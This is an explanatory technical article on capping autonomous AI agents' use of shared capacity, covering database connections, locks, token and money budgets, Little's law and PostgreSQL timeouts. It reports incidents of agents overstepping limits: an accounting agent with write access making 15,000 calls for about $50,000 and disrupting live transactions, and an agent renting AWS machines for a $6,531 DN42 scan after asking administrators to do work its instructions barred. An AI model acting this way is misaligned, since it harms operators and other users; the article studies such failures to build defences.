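# Limiting the resources an autonomous AI agent can use in shared systems

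## What can an agent use up, and why are access permissions not enough?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in a loop until it judges a task done. Each action it takes outside the model, such as a database query or a request to an API (an interface through which programs use a service), is a tool call. Many tool calls go to a shared system, which is a database, service, machine or account whose capacity the agent shares with other users. Access permissions control which parts of a shared system an agent may access, but they don't limit how much of its capacity the agent may use. Engineers set those limits with other mechanisms, most of which were first built for databases and shared computers long before language models existed.

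*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent loop as two alternating steps. The model receives the task and a record of everything gathered so far, and produces either a final answer or one or more tool calls. The surrounding program then runs the calls, adds their results to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. Calls that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. In the paper's measurements, an agent went round this loop 2.4 times on average for trivia questions and up to 36.9 times for coding tasks.

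An agent can also start sub-agents, each running its own loop, to do parts of its task. A run is everything the agent and its sub-agents do for one task, from start to stop. Nobody can list the contents of a run beforehand, because agents invent new sub-tasks in response to what they find (Giurgiu and Nidd, 2025, *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*). In *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), an agent answering questions that required data from two separate databases sent an average of 12.67 queries per task. The typical gap between requests is also close to zero in agent sessions, compared with two to five seconds when a person is typing, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026).

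### Three kinds of resource

Processor time and disk reads are capacities that renew continuously. A processor core that spent one second on an agent's query is free again in the next, but its idle time can't be saved for later. If one user takes too much, the others are delayed. Which capacity runs short depends on the work. When Choi and colleagues had their agents send more requests at once, tasks heavy in local computation ran out of processor time, while coding tasks that wrote many files reached the disk's limits. An operating system can usually take processor time away from a program and give it back later without harm. Operating-systems courses call such a resource preemptable (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *Lecture Notes for Monday, April 1, 2013*, 2013).

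Connections, locks and memory are held resources, meaning that a program takes them, keeps them for a while and returns them. How long a program holds them matters as much as how much it takes. A database connection is an open line between a program and the database, which allows only a fixed number at once. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the default limit is typically 100, and the server reserves three of those for administrators. PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication* explains that once the rest are in use, the server refuses new connections from ordinary users.

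A lock is a temporary claim on data that keeps conflicting operations out. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, even a query that only reads data locks each table it refers to, and it normally keeps the lock until its transaction ends (a transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as one unit). Other queries can still read the table and make ordinary writes to it, but a command that deletes the table, empties it or makes many kinds of change to its structure has to wait until the lock is released, however long that takes. So an agent that opens a transaction, reads a single row and then spends ten minutes on model calls can hold up a database upgrade for that long while using almost no processor time.

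An agent's memory use can vary widely within one run. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a coding agent that used 264 megabytes on average and 4,060 at its peak, which passed within seconds. Forcibly reclaiming held resources tends to destroy work. If the operating system kills an agent's container to recover its memory, the agent loses the context it had built up. Disk space is also a held resource, although agents often fail to release it. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) reports that one task in a commercial price-quoting system left behind 131 megabytes of files, mostly traces and logs.

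Money and model tokens are spent resources, which do not come back when the run ends. A model token is a piece of text, roughly a short word, and providers measure and bill language model use in tokens. Because the program sends the whole record to the model on each round, token use grows faster than the number of rounds. Suppose every round adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 50 rounds the record holds 50,000 tokens, but the program has sent the model 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens. The provider charges for all of them, though perhaps at a discount for text it has already processed.

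Some resources fit more than one category. Scheduling theory has long distinguished renewable resources, which become available again, from nonrenewable ones, such as a project's funds, and it calls resources that are both "doubly constrained". *Project Scheduling with Continuously-Divisible, Doubly Constrained Resources* gives money and energy as examples, since a project may have to limit its spending at each moment as well as in total. An agent with $500 for the month may also need both limits, because it could spend all of it in an hour without exceeding its total.

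### Permission and limit

An access permission specifies a resource and an action, but not an amount. For example, permissions in *AC4A* (2026), an access-control framework for agents, cover actions such as read, write or create on a given resource. An agent that is allowed to read a table can read it a million times unless a separate limit caps the number of reads.

An agent can use a lot of a shared database's resources without changing any data or reading anything it isn't allowed to read. For example, an agent that may only read a sales table with a million rows could write a query that joins the table to itself without specifying which rows match. The database would then start producing a trillion pairs. While it runs, the query occupies a processor and the disk, and holds memory, a connection and a lock. By default, PostgreSQL lets each sorting step use four megabytes of memory before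 it writes temporary files to disk, but PostgreSQL's *Resource Consumption* warns that a complex query can run several such steps at once, so total memory use can be many times the setting. The temporary files have no size limit unless an administrator sets one. The query also costs money if a cloud provider bills for the database by use. Any rows it returns go into the model's record and use tokens on every later round.

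Narrower permissions do not solve this, because they still do not limit how much an agent can use. Teams also have a reason to broaden access. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked through real database incidents at a large technology company. Lack of access, rather than weak reasoning, was mostly what held it back. A team that acts on this finding will give agents access to more of its live systems, and therefore to the capacity of those systems.

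Security catalogues already treat resource use separately from access permissions. The security project OWASP ranks "excessive agency" third and "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for agents, has separate entries for the exposure of sensitive data and database overload, and its controls include checking an agent's queries for efficiency before they reach a production database. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes one for allocating resources by priority or quota. But according to CSF Tools' *SC-6*, that control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, the minimum sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organization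 can therefore meet even the strictest baseline without adopting it.

### A database with 100 connections

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database with 100 connections available to applications. The shop's checkout sends the database 400 requests a second, and each holds a connection for 0.05 seconds, so the checkout uses an average of 20 connections at a time.

Little's law gives the answer. For any system that things enter, stay in for a time and leave,

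L = λW

where L is the average number inside, λ (lambda) the average arrival rate and W the average stay. Here L = 400 × 0.05 = 20 connections. The law takes its name from John Little, who proved it in 1961, and the short proof in Little (2011), *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, needs only division. Watch the database for a period T that begins and ends with no connection in use, count N requests, and add up the time for which each held a connection; call the sum A. The average number in use is A/T. The arrival rate is N/T and the average hold is A/N, and the product of those two is again A/T. The result is exact, and it does not matter whether requests come evenly or in bursts, or in what order the database serves them.

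Suppose someone asks an agent why sales fell in one region last quarter. The agent starts 20 sub-agents, and each sends four queries at once, with each query taking one database connection. These 80 connections and the 20 used by the checkout are all the database allows. If sales then rise and the checkout receives 500 requests a second, it will need 25 connections but won't be able to get the extra five.

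In practice, problems start sooner, because L is an average over time, not a peak. If shoppers act independently, the checkout will need more than 20 connections about 44% of the time, even when sales are steady. If only 20 connections are available and a request fails immediately when none is free, Erlang's loss formula (a standard result from telephone engineering) gives a failure rate of about 16%. With all 100 available, the rate would be practically zero.

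The agent's queries also compete with the checkout for the processor and the disk, so the checkout will probably hold each connection longer. If W rises from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, the checkout needs 40 connections. The 20 it has left can serve at most 200 requests a second, half of what the shoppers are sending.

Counting requests would not show that the agent is causing the problem. If each of its queries runs for 30 seconds, then by Little's law about 2.7 new queries a second (80 ÷ 30) are enough to keep all 80 connections occupied. The checkout sends 150 times as many. A limit of ten requests a second per user would therefore shut down the shop without slowing the agent.

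### When a limit can act

There are four moments at which a limit can act on a tool call:

- Before the system accepts the action. It can still refuse the action, or ask for a smaller one, at almost no cost. Database engineers call this decision admission control.
- While the action waits in a queue. The system can let more urgent work go ahead of it, or drop it if the wait grows too long.
- While the action runs. The system can slow it down or stop it, but the processor time and money already used are gone, and so, often, is the partial result.
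- After its charge is known. Nothing can undo the action by then. The system can only correct the account and decide whether the next action may go ahead.

One limit may act at more than one of these moments. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which every model call and tool call passes through a gateway outside the agent's control. Before a model call, the gateway calculates the most tokens the call could use and reserves that amount from the budget. After the call, it replaces the reserved amount with the actual charge. The design depends on 0 ≤ c ≤ q for every call, where q is the reserved amount and c is the charge. The surrounding infrastructure has to enforce this condition without relying on the agent's own report of its use. The design limits running time, number of calls and size of results separately, since a tool call can occupy a machine for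 an hour without using any model tokens.

The most common limits each restrict something different. A timeout limits how long one operation may run before the system stops it. A quota limits how much of a resource one user or project may hold, or use in a given period. A budget limits the total that a run or account may use, measured in money, model tokens or another unit. A preflight check estimates how much a single action will use before it runs, then allows, changes or refuses the action to keep that estimate within a limit.

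In the shop's case, a quota of 40 connections for the agent and all its sub-agents would have left 60 for the checkout, three times its average need. A ten-second timeout would have freed each connection sooner, but a sub-agent could have sent the same query again straight away. A preflight check that examined the queries one at a time might have passed all 80 if none used many resources by itself. The problem would hardly have shown up in a token budget, because a model uses no tokens while its agent waits for a database to reply.

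## How do agents come to use too much?

An agent can use too many resources even when no one is attacking it and its reasoning is sound. It may retry a failed action, look through an unfamiliar database before answering a question, or hand parts of its task to sub-agents, and each of these is often the right thing to do. A single retry may cost only a few cents, so the operator may not notice the retries until there have been thousands.

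### Reports from open-source projects

Open-source projects usually keep a public list of "issues", where users report faults and ask for features. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the issue lists of 21 agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for agents that had spent more than their users intended. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Each project also had either a setting for limiting cost or tokens, or an issue whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan's search terms included "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit".

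Khan kept 110 of the 167 issues the search found. An issue qualified if it stated a loss in money or tokens, if it described a specific software failure, or if a maintainer (one of the developers in charge of the project) had acknowledged the problem in it. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents of overspending. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for a budget feature, and five are mixed. The most severe incident cost one user about $2,150 and dominates the catalogue's total monetary loss.

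Khan sorted all 110 entries by their main cause:

| Main cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users could not see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context (the record sent to the model) | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

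A retry loop begins when a tool call fails. The program adds the error message to the record and sends the whole record back to the model, which generates the same call again or a similar one. Suppose the record starts at 50,000 tokens and each failed attempt adds 1,000. After 100 retries, the program has sent the model about 10 million tokens and made no progress. After 200, it has sent about 30 million, because each retry includes the error messages from all the earlier ones.

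Loops can also start in the program around the model. Coding agents such as Claude Code condense the record of a session when it gets too long for the model, a step called compaction. Both of the catalogue's Claude Code entries describe compaction repeating in a loop, and one user reported spending $235 in four days. Anthropic fixed that case within two days of the report, but Khan found at least ten more reports of the same symptoms from August to December 2025.

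The context can grow quickly even when nothing fails. In one case, a single image written out as text overflowed the model's context 31 times over. In the agent framework Mastra, a component for observing the agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in one call, so the monitoring itself became a major cost. Mastra's token limiter did not run on every round of the loop. Shortening the record would save tokens, but a maintainer of smolagents, another framework, declined to do it automatically because it "would introduce silent errors". An agent might lose a fact it needed, and nobody would know why its answer was wrong.

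A budget is unreliable if some costs go uncounted. A program that tracks spending normally relies on the model provider for each call's token count, and Khan cites reports of providers leaving some tokens out. If the program cancels an answer partway through, it may never receive the final message that gives the count, and it might then record a cost of zero for a call that the provider still charges for.

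Some frameworks had no budget feature, and their users relied on a limit on the number of rounds instead. But the number of tokens used in a round varies enormously. In the previous section's example, 50 rounds used 1,275,000 tokens. If the same agent also reads a 100,000-token file at the start, sending the file on every round adds five million tokens, so the same 50 rounds use almost five times as many.

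A budget that works for a single agent can fail when that agent delegates work. Two sub-agents may each check the shared budget, see that $10 remains and start $8 of work. Each stays within the limit it saw, but together they overspend by $6. Khan built and tested software that prevents this.

Developers often fixed these bugs quickly, in several cases on the day of the report. Khan found no case in which a project had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it. This is limited evidence that projects fail to prevent overruns, because people rarely file bug reports about losses that did not happen.

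### How far to trust the counts

Khan's catalogue can't show how common overspending is. Khan acknowledges choosing projects partly because they had the problem. An agent project with no cost issues and no cost settings could not have entered the catalogue. Public issues also leave out closed products and anything that companies recorded only internally. Two sources, the LangChain family of projects and Mastra, supply 50 of the 110 entries.

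To reduce the selection problem, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost. Twelve had at least one qualifying issue, and the four main causes appeared again. This suggests that overspending is not limited to the first 21 projects. But one person classified all the issues in this sample, and read only the title and first comment for more than half of the qualifying ones.

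The causes themselves are less certain than the table makes them look. A second person also classified the catalogue's entries, and Khan measured how well the two raters agreed with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. When the raters labelled entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests, they agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%. They would have agreed on about 35% by chance, so κ = (0.89 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or roughly 0.84.

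The two raters often disagreed about which of the eight causes applied (κ = 0.44). If both used the categories in about the proportions shown in the table, they chose the same cause for only a little over half of the entries. They reliably agreed on just two causes, unseen costs (κ = 0.78) and images and other media (κ = 0.65). The low agreement is not surprising, because the causes overlap. A retry loop, for example, also makes the context grow, and it does the most damage where there is no budget feature. The table is therefore better read as a list of things that go wrong than as a ranking.

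The figure of 63 confirmed incidents is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Khan's separate grouping, which does not correspond directly to the four labels that the raters tested.

### Exploring an unfamiliar database

Bug reports contain little about heavy use that comes from normal work. An agent new to a database, for example, has to find out which tables exist, what the columns mean and what the values look like before it can write a useful query. Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley call this agentic speculation and measured it in two experiments.

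In one of them, OpenAI's o3 model attempted 22 tasks twice each, which gave 44 traces (step-by-step records of what the agent did). For example, the agent might have to clean up customer records in one database and match them with data on users' upvotes in another. About half of the attempts gave a correct answer. The researchers labelled each step by hand, then collected another 44 traces in which the prompt included hints from a human expert, such as which column held the relevant information. The average numbers per trace were:

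| Activity | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring specific columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Attempting part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Attempting the entire query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All database queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Without hints, the agent used more than half of its queries only to find out what the databases contained, and only about one in ten to attempt the whole answer. It tended to explore first, but it kept exploring throughout the run.

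The hints cut the total by 18% and partial attempts by 37%. Good documentation can therefore reduce the load on a database even without a limit, but a limit is still needed because the agent sent more than ten queries per task even with hints. These figures are averages from one 2025 model on 22 tasks, and they do not show how many queries the worst runs sent.

Exploration uses model tokens too. Liu and colleagues point out that PostgreSQL keeps hundreds of internal tables and indexes even when users have created none, so a request to list everything in a database can easily return thousands of rows. All of these rows go into the record.

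The other experiment measured how much repeated attempts at the same question overlap. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini make 50 separate attempts at each question in BIRD, a collection of plain-English questions that a model has to turn into database queries. Before a database runs a query, it draws up a plan, which is a tree of steps such as reading a table, filtering its rows and matching them with another table. The researchers counted the sub-plans, or branches of these trees, of each size across the 50 attempts. Often less than 10–20% of them were distinct, so a database that ran every attempt in full would repeat most of the work.

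Some of this repetition comes from the experiment's design, since 50 attempts at one question are bound to overlap. A single agent working through a task step by step may repeat itself less. But developers do run agents in parallel on the same problem, and in the same study, the success rate rose by between 14% and 70% as models made more attempts, either in parallel or one after another. A limit on queries can therefore reduce the number of correct answers.

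Agents also repeat work across runs because each one usually starts without the knowledge that earlier agents gathered, so 100 agents may explore the same tables 100 times. Liu and colleagues propose that databases keep such findings in a shared memory for later agents. They also suggest sharing work between similar queries and giving approximate answers while an agent is still exploring.

### Why the load comes in bursts

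A person exploring a database reads each result before typing the next query, whereas an agent sends no queries while its model is working and then may send several at once.

Suppose an agent's model takes ten seconds to decide on its next step. The agent then sends eight database queries at once, each using one connection for half a second. Over the 10.5-second round, the agent uses an average of 8 × 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 0.4 connections. At its peak it uses eight, about 20 times as many. An administrator who looks only at the average would conclude that the database has room for many such agents.

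Fifty of these agents use about 19 connections on average. If their timing is independent, they will need 48 or more about 3% of the time. But if a scheduler starts all 50 at once with similar tasks, they will probably finish their first model call at about the same time and send 400 queries together. A database with 100 connections could accept only a quarter of those queries, even if it had no other users.

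The remaining 300 then fail or wait. If they fail, the agents will probably try again, and may well do so together because they all received the error at about the same time. A burst can therefore set off the retry loops in Khan's catalogue, even though each agent responds sensibly to its error.

Sub-agents make such bursts more likely because the parent agent starts them together, and they tend to begin with the same exploration. If an agent gives 20 sub-agents one sales region each, each has to find out where the sales figures are, so the most repetitive queries arrive when the database is busiest. The parent could avoid much of this repetition by exploring the database once and telling the sub-agents what it found, which would serve the same purpose as the human expert's hints in the Berkeley experiment.

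### An accounting agent and a null value

A global financial-services company assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it direct read and write access to its billing databases. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks a field that has no value). The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live business transactions.

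The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on what Google Cloud's security consultancy and Google's threat researchers observed in the field. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covered it for the security press, and the details above come from Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the figures, and Mandiant sells services that address the risks it describes.

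The agent probably sent many calls at the same time. It made at least four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. If it had made them one at a time, each would have had to finish within 0.24 seconds, including any time the model needed to decide on the next one, and language models usually take longer than that. Sending calls together also fits Churchill's description of every attempt as another burst of paid calls.

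The agent's spending ran out of control, and there was no hard cap, meaning a budget that stops further use when it is reached. At $3.30 a call, a $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds at its average pace. Churchill argues for having both such a cap and a limit on the rate of calls, and for checking both before each paid action. A spending alert would have left someone less than an hour to see the message, find the agent and stop it, assuming the charges showed up at once.

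A cap might not have protected the business transactions. Churchill blames the agent's permission to write directly to live financial systems. That seems a more likely cause than a shortage of capacity, since four calls a second is a light load for most databases unless each call starts a heavy operation. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections, it could not have damaged live records, but it could still have run up the bill, so the company also needed a spending limit.

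### An attempt to scan DN42

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an agent belonging to a user called JertLinc asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could connect and index the network. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30 from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the agent had been running cloud machines for the project. Lan Tian (2026), a member of the network, gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

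The agent told the administrators that its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories, so it wanted them to do the registration. Scanning was not forbidden, and Lan Tian writes that scans are relatively common on DN42 and that many members do not object to them. The agent was barred from editing files but allowed to rent computers, even though only renting computers could produce a large bill.

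Indexing a network also has no obvious stopping point. Lan Tian's account discusses how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, the range of private internet addresses that DN42 draws on. The first eight bits of each address are fixed and the other 120 are free, so the range contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. At a million addresses a second, a complete scan would take around 4 × 10²² years. A sensible scan would cover only the small part that members use, but an agent that tries to scan the whole range can always find a reason to rent more machines.

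The one limit the agent mentioned was that its AWS access key would expire the following week. If the whole bill built up during the 24 hours, the agent was spending about $270 an hour, and a full week at that rate would have cost about $46,000. An expiry date limits spending only if something else limits the rate, such as a quota on the number and size of machines the agent may run at once.

The agent's own choices may not explain the entire bill, because members of the network also tried to make it waste outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. Whatever the cause, the operator paid, and a hard cap on the operator's account would have limited the loss. At $270 an hour, the agent would have reached a $500 cap in less than two hours.

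Limiting the length of each operation would have helped less in both incidents. The accounting agent's bill came from the number of its calls, and it could have started a new call whenever the system stopped an old one. In the DN42 case, the agent was renting cloud machines. The request to start one takes only moments, but the machine normally keeps running, and costing money, until someone switches it off.

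## What does a timeout stop, and what does it miss?

A timeout is one of the easiest limits to set, because nobody has to predict how many resources an action will use. How much it protects a shared system depends on what the clock measures and whether the work stops when time runs out.

### Clocks in the database

PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes five timeouts. Some stop a statement, which is a single command such as a query. Others end the whole session, which closes the connection and releases its locks.

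| Setting | What it times | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| `statement_timeout` | One statement, from its arrival at the server to its completion | The statement |
| `lock_timeout` | Each separate wait for a lock | The statement |
| `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` | A pause between commands inside an open transaction | The session |
| `transaction_timeout` | A whole transaction, busy or idle | The session |
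| `idle_session_timeout` | A pause between commands outside a transaction | The session |

All five are off by default. Version 19, released in November 2026, logs long waits for locks by default, according to its release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026), but logging a wait does not end it.

In the earlier example, the agent held a lock through ten minutes of model calls. A statement timeout would not stop it, because its only statement finishes in milliseconds. An idle-in-transaction timeout of one minute would end the session and release the lock. But if the agent sends a small query every 30 seconds, the idle clock restarts each time, and only the transaction timeout will stop it.

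Schneider (2026), in *How Blocking-Lock Brownouts Can Escalate from Row-Level to Complete System Outages*, ran two tests on an ordinary application that completed about 700 transactions a second. Twenty seconds into each test, one transaction locked a row that the others needed and did not release it. In one test, the connection holding the lock sat idle, so a 20-second idle timeout ended it and the application recovered. In the other, a bug returned the connection to the connection pool (a fixed set of open connections that clients borrow and return) with the transaction still open. Other parts of the application kept using that connection, so the idle timeout never fired. Throughput stayed near zero until a 40-second transaction timeout ended the session.

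PostgreSQL's documentation advises against setting the statement, lock and transaction timeouts in the server's main configuration file, where they would apply to every session. An operator can instead set them for the database user that the agents connect as. These are only defaults that any session can change, so an agent that can send any command can switch them off. To enforce the limits, either the tool that passes on the agent's queries has to reject such commands, or a separate program has to cancel queries that have run too long.

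None of these timeouts covers a whole run. An agent can send a thousand five-second queries without reaching a ten-second statement timeout. The program that runs the agent has to time the whole run, and it can also time each tool call. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout on every request. A program may restart the timer when a tool reports progress, but the standard also recommends a maximum that progress reports cannot extend, since a faulty tool might keep reporting progress forever.

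### When the client stops waiting

A tool-call timeout normally runs on the client's side, so when it expires, the client stops waiting but the server may keep working. Materialize's *MCP_REQUEST_TIMEOUT*, a note in the database's code documentation, warns that the caller gets an error while the query may continue until it finishes or someone cancels it separately. The same can happen with actions that change something. In LiveKit's *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a developer describes an agent that reported a failure to its user even though the tool had created the calendar events.

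Abandoned queries become dangerous when clients retry, because each retry adds a query while the old one still holds its connection. In Schneider's test, clients sent a cancel request when they gave up, and PostgreSQL acts on such requests immediately. But the clients connected through two copies of PgBouncer, a program that manages a connection pool in front of PostgreSQL. About half of the cancel requests went to the wrong copy, which could not pass them on. The clients then closed their connections, but by default PostgreSQL does not check whether a client is still there while its query waits for a lock. The abandoned queries accumulated until the server refused all new connections, so one locked row caused an outage of the whole database. Schneider prevented the outage by configuring the two copies to forward each other's cancel requests, although queries that needed the locked row still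 had to wait.

PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes the server check during a query whether the client is still connected. Schneider's *Postgres client_connection_check_interval* (2026) repeated the test with and without it. Without the check, the server reached its limit of 100 connections six seconds after the fault, and the outage lasted another 46 seconds. With a check every two seconds, the number of connections levelled off at around 30 and the application kept working, though slowly. With a check every 15 seconds, the outage still occurred.

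Little's law explains the difference. Connections reached 100 in six seconds, so clients were abandoning roughly 15 a second. If the server keeps each one for two seconds, it holds about 15 × 2 = 30 at a time. If it keeps each one for 15 seconds, it needs about 225 connections, more than twice what it has.

Schneider wants the check on by default. Lane (2026), replying on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, calls that a "nonstarter". If a client disconnects while the server is changing data, the server has always finished the change, and Lane expects that some users depend on this. That is a good reason not to change the default for everybody, but a much weaker reason not to turn the check on for agents alone, particularly agents that only read data.

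Cancelling a query can require a free connection. *Query Sniper* describes a program that the payments company Square wrote to stop abandoned queries on MySQL, another open-source database. MySQL's standard Java driver cancels a query by opening a second connection and sending a command to kill the first. If runaway queries have taken every connection, the driver may be unable to send the command. Square wanted to keep one connection open for this purpose, but the driver did not expose the identifier Square needed. Square still credits the program with preventing "a fair few outages".

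### Passing a deadline down the chain

A tool call often passes through several programs before it reaches a database. If each program applies its own 60-second timeout from the moment it receives the request, the last one may still be running long after the first has timed out. Setting one deadline at the start and passing the remaining time along with each call fixes this.

gRPC's *Deadlines* explains how this works in gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs. Suppose a client asks for a user's profile and allows two seconds. The profile server spends half a second on its own work and then calls a billing server, which receives a timeout of 1.5 seconds. gRPC sends the remaining time instead of the time of day because the clocks on two machines may disagree. If the billing server has not finished when the 1.5 seconds are up, all three programs stop waiting at about the same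 moment. gRPC sets no deadline by default, however, and in some programming languages developers have to turn on the passing of deadlines themselves.

The same method would work for an agent's run. If a run has ten minutes and the agent starts a sub-agent after four, the sub-agent gets six. If the sub-agent sends a query with 30 seconds left, the query gets 30 seconds, even if the usual limit is 60. Square's program similarly gave each query only the time left for the request that caused it.

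A deadline still depends on every program in the chain stopping its own work. gRPC cancels the call, but the application must stop anything it started for that call. The MCP Ruby SDK, a software library for building tools, does not forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for the cancel signal (*Cancellation*). Under the MCP standard, a server may ignore a cancel message if it cannot cancel the request.

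A timeout in the database is a useful backstop, and it should expire a little before the tool-call timeout so that the query stops on the server and the agent receives a clear error. According to a reply on the forum of MotherDuck, a cloud database company, the company's tool for agents stops after 55 seconds because Anthropic's Claude app times out at 60 without an error message.

### What a timeout bounds

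In the shop's database, the agent and its sub-agents sent 80 queries at once. One connection in use for one second is a connection-second, so with a 60-second timeout a single round can use at most

80 × 60 = 4,800 connection-seconds.

If the agent retries each query three times, it makes four attempts per query, and the maximum is 19,200 connection-seconds. Retries in different programs multiply, so if the database library also retries each of the agent's attempts three times, there can be 16 attempts per query and 76,800 connection-seconds. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* therefore recommends limiting the number of retries or the total time they take. Even then, the agent can start another round with new queries, so the total has no upper limit unless the number of rounds or the length of the run is also limited.

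The timeout also does little to help the checkout while the queries are running. The 80 queries leave it only 20 connections, for up to a minute without retries and up to four minutes with them. A limit of ten simultaneous queries would leave 70 connections free after the checkout has taken its usual 20. The agent's 80 queries could still use 4,800 connection-seconds, but over eight minutes. The limit would also slow the agent down. If each query takes 30 seconds, the round would take four minutes instead of half a minute.

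A limit on simultaneous queries and a deadline for the run together cap the agent's total connection time. With ten connections and ten minutes, the agent can use at most 6,000 connection-seconds, however many retries or rounds it runs.

This holds only if queries stop on the server when the agent stops waiting for them. Suppose the agent's program allows ten queries at a time and stops waiting for each after 60 seconds, but the server takes five minutes to finish each one. The program starts ten new queries a minute, so the server ends up running 50. The limit therefore has to count connections on the server. PgBouncer can limit the server connections it opens for a database, and an operator can give agents their own entry with a limit of ten, but there is no limit by default. Its count may also miss abandoned queries, since in Schneider's test PgBouncer kept opening connections while the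 old ones were still occupied. PostgreSQL's own connection limit for a database user counts the connections that abandoned queries still occupy.

### Elapsed time as a measure of cost

A timeout works even on actions that nobody understands in advance. For instance, it will stop a query that is waiting for a lock, a delay that an estimate of the query's own work would not have predicted. Elapsed time is also the right measure for held resources such as connections and locks, because a query that waits for a minute keeps others from using its connection for as long as one that computes for a minute.

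A timeout limits elapsed time, which is a poor measure of processor time, disk reads and money. A query that runs on eight processor cores for 50 seconds uses 400 core-seconds but stays within a 60-second limit. The same limit stops a query that waits 61 seconds for a lock, even though it does almost no work. A timeout also allows short actions no matter how much money they cost, as with the requests for cloud machines in the DN42 case.

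Timeouts can also waste the most work when a system is busiest. Suppose four queries each need 20 seconds of processor time and share one core equally. Each would take 80 seconds, so a 60-second timeout stops all four after 15 seconds of work each. The core has worked for a minute without completing a query, whereas it would have completed three if it had run them one after another. If the agents then retry, they repeat the same work under the same conditions.

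Some databases also limit measured work. PingCAP's *Manage Queries That Consume More Resources Than Expected (Runaway Queries)* explains that its database, TiDB, can act on a query that exceeds a set running time, number of keys (entries read) or number of resource units, which combine several kinds of use. The key and resource-unit limits apply only to queries that read data. Oracle's *Manage Runaway SQL Statements on Autonomous AI Database* gives an example with limits of 120 seconds and 1,000 megabytes of disk reads and writes. A large scan on a disk that delivers 500 megabytes a second would reach the megabyte limit in two seconds. Like a timeout, these limits need no prediction, whereas other databases compare a query with its expected resource use.

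Long, legitimate jobs are harder to accommodate. The MotherDuck reply concerned a user who wanted to build a table from over a billion rows, which could not finish within 55 seconds. It passed on a suggestion from Claude to start the job on the server without waiting for it to finish, then check on it with short queries. That solves the user's problem, but the tool-call timeout no longer limits the job because each call is short. The job then needs its own time limit on the server.

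### Choosing the value

Past running times are a good starting point for choosing a timeout. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon uses them for calls between its services. Engineers first decide what share of normal calls they are willing to cut off by mistake, such as 0.1%. They then set the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of past calls finished (the 99.9th percentile). AWS warns that if the timeout is too low, a small slowdown can become a complete outage because every request times out and is retried.

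An agent makes many queries in a run, so even a small chance of a false timeout on each one adds up. If that chance is 0.1% per query, independently of the others, a run with 13 queries has a 1.3% chance of at least one false timeout, and a run with 100 queries has a 9.5% chance. If it is 1% per query, those figures rise to 12% and 63%.

The method also needs a lot of data. In a sample of 1,000 queries, there is a 37% chance that none is longer than the true 99.9th percentile, in which case any value taken from the sample will be too low. The sample should include busy periods, and it should come from agents, because the operator can't estimate how long an exploratory query takes from the checkout's 0.05-second requests. Once a timeout is in force, the operator can't see how long the stopped queries would have run. TiDB's dry-run mode avoids this by recording the queries that exceed a proposed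 limit without stopping them.

A single timeout for all queries has to be long enough for the slowest legitimate one, which is why Square rejected a server-wide timeout. An operator can set separate limits for exploration and long reports by giving each its own database user. If the 99.9th percentile of report running times is 20 minutes, a timeout at that level barely protects the checkout, so the operator has to run very few reports at once or run them on a copy of the database.

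## How do databases keep heavy queries from crowding out other users?

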